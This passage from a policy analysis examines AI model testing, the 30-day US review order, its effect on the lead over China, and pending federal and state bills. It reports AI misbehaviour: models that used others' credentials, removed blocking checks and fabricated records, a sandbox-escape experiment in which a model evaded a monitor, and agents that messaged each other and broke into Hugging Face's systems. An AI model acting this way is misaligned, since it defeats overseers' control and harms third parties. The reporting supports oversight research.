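Some models are not given to testers before launch, as happened with Mythos 5.1 and AISI. The American record is also thin because CAISI halted its publications. Nobody outside the agencies can tell what share of serious faults official tests catch. The published cases probably make official testing look more effective than it is, since a missed fault becomes public only when someone else finds it.

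### Repeated tests, embedded evaluators and monitoring

Evaluators know most of these limits and have proposed ways round them. The simplest is to keep testing. AISI tests systems before and after release and passes its findings to developers, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Repeated testing lets evaluators catch changes in a model and try newly discovered attacks, but it doesn't help much if the model recognises the test every time.

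Developers are therefore trying to make tests more realistic, but this is difficult. OpenAI has built simulations from real, anonymised conversations, Infobae reports, but a model may still notice that it is being tested if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies, and a setting that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the agents' findings depend on their access and resources, and do not show how often the same behaviour occurs in real use.

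Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for a time, can see much that a visiting tester cannot. They can follow a model through training and internal use, and compare how it behaves in tests with how it behaves in actual use, as Hsu and Arnesen could because they had OpenAI's logs. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the monitoring flaw that two outside researchers found at OpenAI in the summer. But those researchers were there by invitation. A government that relied on embedded staff would need the right to place them and to report what they found. Otherwise it would depend on the developer as much as it does now.

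Monitoring after release shows how models behave in real use, including in situations that no tester imagined. It can also stop an action before it does harm. Yet in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

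In one experiment, AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, according to iFeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed less than 15 per cent. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs.

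A monitor that also reads the model's reasoning has more evidence, but newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. In the sandbox experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

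## What do reviews cost in innovation, and how is the balance struck?

A longer review lets official testers try more attacks and read more transcripts, but it also delays the release of a finished model to customers. In May 2026 American officials and companies argued over how long was reasonable. A draft of the June executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some developers wanted 14. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order that allowed 30 days.

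### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would let developers release risky new models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". In the United States, companies cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that Hassett wanted to give everybody a "clear roadmap".

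Some critics point to the FDA's delays. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the agency approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Experts estimate that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Delaying an AI model could also do harm that nobody records, for example if the model would have found a flaw in a hospital's software before an attacker did. But unlike propranolol, a model that is good at hacking helps attackers as well as defenders once it is on general release, so the case for waiting is stronger than for the drug.

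Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, worried more about the reviewing agency's power. An agency that can hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, and Loesel expected the demands to spread from security to the content of a model's output. China began in 2022 with a register of algorithms, which became a licensing system as regulators withheld approval from models whose content they disliked. The parallel is loose, because China made registration compulsory from the start. Loesel preferred a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that would need no new law. Developers would share a model with CAISI a few weeks before release if it had materially new abilities.

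The draft order was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. According to PPC Land (2026), the seven-page draft let developers choose whether to give the government a model up to 90 days before other trusted partners got it, and it ruled out mandatory licensing in the same words as the signed order. Tech Policy Press found only one mandatory provision, which required the Attorney General to enforce the law against people who use AI to break into computers. Some Republican politicians wanted more, and had written to Trump to demand government approval of "potentially dangerous" systems, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

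### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on the plan, according to The Information. OpenAI supported the order, Semafor reported. Companies complained that 90 days was too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. Some developers preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, two people told KRDO. An industry source told Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026) that it was unclear whether a company could let allied countries test a model while the US government had it.

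David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, at first indicated that he could accept the draft. Late on 20 May he began to object that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it. The next morning he phoned Trump without telling his staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which summarises reports in the Washington Post and Politico. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already on their way.

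Accounts differ on who else lobbied the president. Several outlets reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run companies that develop AI models, had also called Trump before the decision. Musk denied it and said he still did not know what was in the order. Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Semafor's sources said opponents of the order had allies in the vice president's office and in the National Economic Council, whose director had proposed the FDA model two weeks earlier.

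Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former Senate adviser on AI, called pre-release testing a "reasonable idea" but thought it could greatly slow development if it took too long (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put the matter off forever. Trump approved the text on 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. The 30-day figure therefore seems to reflect what companies would tolerate. None of the press accounts includes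 an estimate of how long the tests would take.

Sacks also claimed some success. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), he had secured the shorter period, kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. He had also pushed for the clause against licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and included that clause, so Sacks had either won those points earlier or merely defended them. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only two notable differences between the texts: the shorter period and a formal role for the Commerce Secretary in the consultations. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war".

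Critics on both sides remained unhappy with the order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called it a win for the "military-industrial complex".

Sacks argued that developers could comply with a 30-day review without delaying their releases. This could be true if a company hands over a model while its own staff are still testing it. It is less likely if officials insist on a version very close to the final one, which people briefed on the framework said officials would prefer.

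### Does a month's delay hand the lead to China?

On 30 June, after the government had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such moves could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win in developing and selling models abroad. CAISI's estimates of the American lead can be used to check the warning about development. The table shows what share of the lead a delay would use up, based on CAISI's May estimate and the shorter gaps in its July assessment of GLM-5.2.

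| Estimated American lead | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (overall, May) | 6% | 12% | 37% |
| 6 months (overall, July) | 8% | 16% | 49% |
| 4 months (cyber only, July) | 11% | 25% | 74% |

Trump's worry about the draft was reasonable. If all 90 days of review had delayed release, they could have used up over a third of the overall lead CAISI had just measured and, by the later figures, about three-quarters of the lead in cyber skill. Cutting the review to 30 days reduced that possible delay by two-thirds.

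But these percentages exaggerate the harm, because CAISI compares the dates on which models became public. While a model is under review, customers can't use it, but its developer can keep building the next one. Suppose an American company plans to release models on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September, and a Chinese equivalent of each appears eight months after the planned date. A 30-day review of each model moves the American releases to 31 January, 31 May and 1 October. The public lead falls to about seven months at the first release and stays there through the third, because the delays do not accumulate.

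The delay would add up if the review also slowed work inside the company, as the framework's reported limits on employees' access could. If a new model made a company's research 20 per cent faster, 30 days of work without it would have taken only 25 days with it. The company would fall five days behind with each covered release, or 20 days a year with four releases. After several years, this would matter more than the one-month delay in public release. Restricting internal use may well be worth it for security, but it is the part of the framework most likely to slow American research.

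A delay may also hold back Chinese developers. Many people believe that these companies owe much of their progress to distilling American models, though several of the companies deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. To the extent that they depend on distillation, a review delays their models too, because they cannot distil an American model until they have access to it. The American lead then shrinks by less than the length of the review.

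In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Sacks took the result as evidence that the United States should not slow development with excessive regulation, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. But Washington's delays of 18 and 12 days do not explain the result, because Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, after officials had cleared both American models for wide release. Kimi K3's lead was also confined to certain skills. In the simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI found that the model completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

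By November, Chinese models appeared to be falling further behind the frontier, whereas the gap should have narrowed after June if reviews were giving China the lead. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and suggests that Chinese models could now fall as much as nine months behind. It attributes the change to tighter limits on renting American chips and better defences against distillation.

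Such estimates are rough, however. When CAISI reported in May that the gap was growing, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an independent index that showed the gap staying about the same. A 30-day change would be almost impossible to detect in such figures. Chips and distillation probably affect the lead much more than a month of testing does.

### Customers, partners and smaller companies

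*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a delay does not by itself favour one customer over another, because they all wait together. But a company can be at a disadvantage if a competitor gets early access as a trusted partner. A bank that can use a new model six weeks before its rivals may improve its fraud detection as well as its security.

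On the day Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the discretion it gave the NSA's director could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) also reports that Anthropic was giving 150 more organisations access to Mythos. Adding partners reduces the advantage each one has, but it also gives thieves more places to steal access from.

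Hayes and colleagues note that when the next version of a model fixes a known fault, a 30-day hold leaves customers with that fault for another month. Large companies can usually build a workaround, but a small one may have to take engineers off other work to do so. A developer could shorten the wait by releasing the fix separately, though that may not be possible when the fix comes from retraining the model.

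The burden on small developers depends on where officials set the threshold for review. A secure testing environment with detailed access logs costs money, and a company with one product has less revenue to pay for it than OpenAI does. The reported framework leaves out less advanced models, so a newcomer would face this cost just as it caught up with the leaders, when a month without sales could hurt it most. Fortune (2026) reports that some smaller companies did attend the August briefing.

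Uncertainty may cost companies more than a known delay, because they can plan around the delay. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that the June action against Anthropic disrupted customers because they had already begun to use the model. Hayes and colleagues advise businesses not to promise features that depend on an unreleased model, and to build products that can switch to another developer's model. Businesses must pay for these precautions even if the government never delays a release.

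Foreign customers have more to fear, because they have no vote in the United States and the June restrictions explicitly applied to them. At a G7 summit lunch that month with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned about a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He said this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products, National Law Review reports. Macron was objecting to sudden cut-offs, and a review that ended before a model went on sale would not take away a model that foreign companies were already using.

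A customer who wants to avoid American control has few good options. The United States and China have roughly 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to National Law Review, and many "sovereign" models, built to reduce dependence on other countries, start from an American or Chinese one. Singapore's main national model is now based on one from Alibaba. Chinese open-weight models carry their own legal and security risks, but no government can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own machines. Stratfor's warning is therefore more convincing about foreign sales than about development. A month's review barely affects what American laboratories can build, but an unexplained ban gives buyers a lasting reason to choose a supplier who cannot cut them off.

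### What the time can buy

Supporters of a delay mainly argue that it allows time to fix software. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It measured that gap at four to seven months for cyber skills.

The order's timetable uses up some of this time, because the government gets the model 30 days before trusted partners do. Suppose an open-weight equivalent will appear four months after a model is ready. Partners who receive the model immediately have four months to find and fix flaws. If the government alone has it for the first 30 days, they have three months, and under the May draft they could have had only one. Officials can use their period to find flaws and protect government networks, but banks, hospitals and software makers have to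 do most of the patching. A long government-only review could leave these defenders worse off than no review, unless officials share what they find.

A second claimed benefit is trust. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in response to the order that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, with technical expertise and broad input, to promote accountability and public trust. Buyers might well prefer a model that has passed an official test. But they cannot tell what a pass means while the framework is secret, and some foreign buyers may be wary of a model that an American intelligence agency has had for a month.

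Supporters can also argue that regular reviews would make sudden bans less likely, because officials would find problems before customers depended on a model. The Fable case gives this argument only limited support, because the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch even though government testers had worked on its safeguards beforehand. Early testing prevents a ban only if officials and the developer have already agreed what problems would be serious enough to justify one.

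### Ways to reduce the cost

A capability threshold limits reviews to the models most likely to be dangerous. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark that can measure dangerous abilities is a sturdier basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. Sacks wanted the June order to cover only models that represent a big jump in cyber skill, such as Mythos, not routine updates. A developer that released six versions a year might then have to wait for a review of only one. But several small updates can add up to a big jump without any of them triggering a review. Officials could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one they reviewed, instead of with the version just before it.

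The right deadline depends on what the testers need to do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range in four days, so the 14 days that some companies wanted could be enough for automated cyber tests if staff and equipment were ready. That would be too short if several developers submitted models at once or if testers had to investigate an unexpected result. The draft's 90 days would have allowed time for a laboratory trial with novices, which would be a good argument for the longer period if the order's benchmark covered biology as well as cyber.

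The June order limits the government's access to 30 days, but it sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for approving trusted partners, so either step could lengthen a developer's wait. A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when it passes. Officials could treat silence as clearance, which would protect developers from an agency that was merely slow but would also let a dangerous model through if the testers were overwhelmed. Allowing one extension, if officials gave the developer written reasons, would reduce that risk without leaving the wait open-ended.

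Publishing the criteria would not delay developers, and officials could still keep the benchmark secret. Developers could plan their launches around the review, and rejected partners could see whether officials had treated them fairly. But officials would lose some freedom to respond to a danger they had not foreseen when they wrote the criteria.

Defenders would benefit most if a small group of software makers and infrastructure operators received the model at the same time as the government. They could begin patching a month earlier without changing the public launch date. However, the model might leak, or do damage on a partner's network, before official testers understood it. To limit this risk, officials could keep the group very small until the first test results came in, which may take only days.

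If the United States and China both held back their models for 30 days, neither would gain on the other, and the argument about the lead would no longer apply. WIRED reports that the signing left Bessent free to explore talks with Beijing about a similar framework for advanced models. Each country would need a way to check that the other was waiting, but a government cannot easily tell from abroad when a company has finished a model.

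## What would the proposed laws and pledges change?

In late September 2026 the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Members of Congress have since drafted or revised three bills that would create legal duties and let the government block a dangerous model. The pact's first deadline is 31 December 2026. Most of the strictest bill's provisions would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, and Trump would probably veto it.

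### The September pact

The signatories were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls to track what their models can do, internal teams for this work, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

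The dates for the voluntary pact came out of the companies' 3 December meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's coordinating body. The companies are to set up their teams and hire auditors by 31 December. The committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and will judge whether the companies are keeping to the pact. iDNES.cz describes the year-end date as the companies' own commitment, whereas *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force set it.

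Some breaches would be easy to spot, such as a company failing to name an auditor by New Year's Day. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the auditor had seen the right records, or whether the company's internal controls would catch a dangerous ability. The company's own staff would probably notice such a failure first, then perhaps its auditor and the committee, which the companies themselves are assembling. Neither iDNES.cz nor AP mentions any duty to publish the auditors' findings or any penalty for breaking the pact.

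Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thinks commercial pressure makes such promises hard to keep. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his argument that the industry faces a collective action problem. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to rivals that don't, even if they would all prefer that everyone slowed down. Anthropic's recent conduct is some evidence against this. Amodei says the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. But rivals are not obliged to wait as well, and Amodei is now asking for a law that would require them to.

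Two weeks before the pact, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory, because voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". The best reply is that the pact can start now. An auditor hired this month could find a fault that no law would require anyone to look for until 2028, and a later law could make the same audits mandatory.

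### Three bills on frontier models

Hashim and colleagues find that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The table compares the bills as they stood in early December 2026.

| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
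|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Senator Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Trigger | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Release of an advanced model | In the July version, a developer's heavy spending on AI research |
| Tester | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
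| Standard | Binding, set by the government | Whatever federal approval requires | No binding federal safety standard |
| Blocking power | The Commerce Secretary can stop a release | No release without approval | The government can halt higher-risk models |

The sponsors have said much less about appeals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" under SAFE but names no court or time limit. Hashim and colleagues mention no appeal under any of the bills, and give a start date only for SAFE. Under the general law on federal agencies, a developer could normally challenge a refusal in court, unless Congress exempted these decisions as it did most decisions on export controls. A right of appeal would be a change from June, when Anthropic had to negotiate in private. But a court case may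 take months, and a new model can lose much of its commercial value in that time.

### Government evaluators inside companies

Representatives Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before staff could use it widely and before its release. Developers would also have to maintain safety frameworks and report incidents, and could face civil penalties for violations.

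Testing models before companies use them internally would cover a period that a review at launch misses. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in May 2026, about two months before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. An evaluator with access to the logs might have seen the messages and asked what the agents were doing. But the agents attacked during a test, so requiring tests before deployment would not by itself have prevented the intrusion. Evaluators would also need authority over how companies run their tests.

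CAISI has too little money for such a scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of proposals by OpenAI, points out that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If CAISI placed six evaluators in each of the five companies with which it has agreements, at $300,000 per evaluator including overheads, it would spend $9 million a year, almost all of its current $10 million. If Congress passed the requirement without funding it, companies would either wait for overworked testers or get a superficial check.

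Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to see risks as the staff do. CAISI could rotate evaluators between companies, but would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes embedding them worthwhile.

SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, might be able to claim damages from OpenAI for the July intrusion without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended it. This would give companies a financial reason to secure their tests even when officials aren't monitoring them. But the Institute for Security and Technology says the hard part of OpenAI's similar proposal is turning the principle into a workable standard. A court would have to decide, for instance, what counts as unintended when a customer has given an agent vague instructions.

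Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE's biggest problem. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate Britain's AISI has estimated, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. CAISI needs time to recruit staff and write standards, but Congress could shorten the wait by requiring incident reports at once, since companies can file those before the evaluators are in place.

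### A speed limit on AI research

SAFE is the first of these bills to address the pace of development. It would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to a company's development, and require the company to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement, so each generation may arrive faster than the last.

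A limit on capability growth would need a reliable measure. CAISI already scores models on a common scale, and the top score among American models rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months to April 2026. CAISI could tell a company not to exceed its previous model's score by more than, say, 200 points. But the company would not know the new model's score until it had trained it, and the scale becomes imprecise once models solve nearly every task. Inputs such as computing power are easier to check in advance, but limiting them would miss progress from better training methods, which AI researchers may be especially good at finding.

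Amodei proposed another approach on 30 November, under which a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. A 90-day wait would set a company back 15 days if the model made its research 20 per cent faster, and 45 days if the model doubled its speed. The rule would therefore slow a company most when AI was speeding up its research most, which is when supporters think a slowdown matters most.

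Amodei also proposed risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks a slowdown is not enough. His bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safeguards in place.

One objection to an American speed limit is that Chinese developers would not observe it. Amodei accepts part of this objection and opposes a full pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A limit that gave up only part of the American lead over China would be easier to defend, but estimates of that lead differ by several months, so CAISI would have to set the limit without knowing exactly how much delay would erase the lead.

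### Approval before release

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, which in effect formalises the administration's current approach. Independent organisations would test a model, and the developer could not release it without approval.

The government has already done some of the technical work that licensing would require. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights observed in June that Trump's executive order rules out mandatory licensing but also builds the "scaffolding" for it, a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. MONITOR would add the legal requirement that the order rules out. The new regulator would still need to adapt the benchmark, because the NSA's version is secret and measures only cyber skills.

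Licensing gives officials a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a harmful model more readily than for a delay. Supporters can answer that developers of the most capable American models already wait for informal clearance, so Congress would be replacing unwritten conditions with written ones. This is a good reply for the models that officials already hold back, but a weaker one for any that developers can now launch without asking the government.

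Approval at release would also do nothing about harm from a company's internal use of a model. On this point SAFE is clearly better.

### Independent verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing a much larger discussion draft. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as fast for Congress on any subject. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the act would mainly require developers to disclose details of their frontier models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and let independent verification organisations check their work.

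According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, tying these duties to substantial spending on AI research spares smaller innovators. Spending is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly. The law could miss a company that cheaply copied a leading model's abilities and cover one that spent heavily on a harmless specialised model.

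Trahan has since reworked the bill. The new version expands incident reporting and requires disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Apparently, it would require companies to disclose how far they had automated their research but, unlike SAFE, would not limit that automation.

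Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues that technology changes too fast for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he favours a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Several verifiers might try different attacks on a model and find faults that one official test would miss. They could also pay salaries that CAISI cannot match.

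But competition could reward the verifier who is easiest on clients, particularly if the developer chooses and pays. Without a binding federal standard, two verifiers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and officials would have no agreed threshold for blocking it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because the country has only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A verifier that lost one of these clients might lose a fifth of its business. CAISI could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning verifiers to companies and publishing the verifiers' error rates.

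### Emergency orders, incident reports and the courts

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced systems would have to build in a way to shut them down. The department would consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and could also order a temporary slowdown.

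Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June, so developers can already shut down closed services when they choose. The bill would mainly give the government clear legal authority, which it arguably lacked in June. It would do little about open-weight models running on other people's computers. Kyler also doubts that a shutdown mechanism would work on a system capable of deception. A switch that cuts power to the developer's servers does not depend on the model's cooperation, but it would not stop a copy the model had placed elsewhere.

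Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report security breaches and other incidents to the Commerce Department. The burden is modest, and reports from several companies could reveal a fault they share. But developers cannot report an incident until someone notices it, and Anthropic took until August to find one that happened in January.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give judges the main role in blocking a model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, to be blocked, a model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a risk within 72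 hours of finishing their assessment, and the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

The ban on Fable 5 would probably have failed this test. The public evidence was a jailbreak that produced one exploit, which every model Anthropic tried could also write. Whether this favours the draft depends on whether officials had better evidence in secret. The draft would also explicitly bar other agencies from suspending a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous release harder than it is now. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the word "imminent" could prevent officials from acting on a serious danger that would take months to develop. Amodei's November proposals, which include mandatory safety thresholds,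 go well beyond the draft.

### What states already require

California's SB 53 already requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and update it every year, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The framework must cover independent assessments, the protection of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, developers must publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

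New York's RAISE Act is similar. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that both laws define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident causes the deaths, injuries or damage. A model that helped criminals carry out thousands of small, separate attacks might therefore fall outside this definition, whatever the total damage.

Neither state reviews models the way CAISI does, and neither makes developers wait for approval. The reporting rules also have gaps, because several categories of critical incident require actual harm, such as injury or loss of property. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that state laws may be poorly suited to events like the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed to the EU's AI Office and the public.

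Illinois legislators went further with a bill requiring outside audits. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 in May, and by September Trahan's office listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, calling audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups. But the bill applied to large developers with revenues above $500 million, so few start-ups would have to pay for an audit.

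The first FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, because its supporters wanted one set of national rules. Trahan's version of 19 November instead lets a state law stand if it is more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If a federal law covered more kinds of incident than California's but allowed 30 days to report them, each would be more protective in one respect, and a court would probably have to decide which California rules survived.

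### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure may reflect anger about data centres more than support for testing models.

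Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce MONITOR and FRONTIER. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, which means at least four Republicans if every Democrat agrees. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat supported the override, it would also need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

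Trump has given little sign that he would sign a strict bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September he thought the government already had adequate powers. But Republicans are not united behind him. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz were then negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a "duty of care". Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary would be able to ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions, and to send government auditors to test their products.

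Of the three main bills, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision of FRONTIER. In November, Beyer and Moran helped found a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, which already has more than two dozen members. But some incoming committee leaders oppose a select panel on AI because they want to keep their jurisdictions, and a bill that several committees must approve usually moves slowly.

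Incident reporting and outside audits have the best chance of becoming law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Sponsors could also attach a reporting duty to a bill that Trump wants, as members of both parties are trying to do with chip controls and this year's defence bill. Licensing and limits on capability growth would probably require a different president or an accident serious enough to change Trump's mind.
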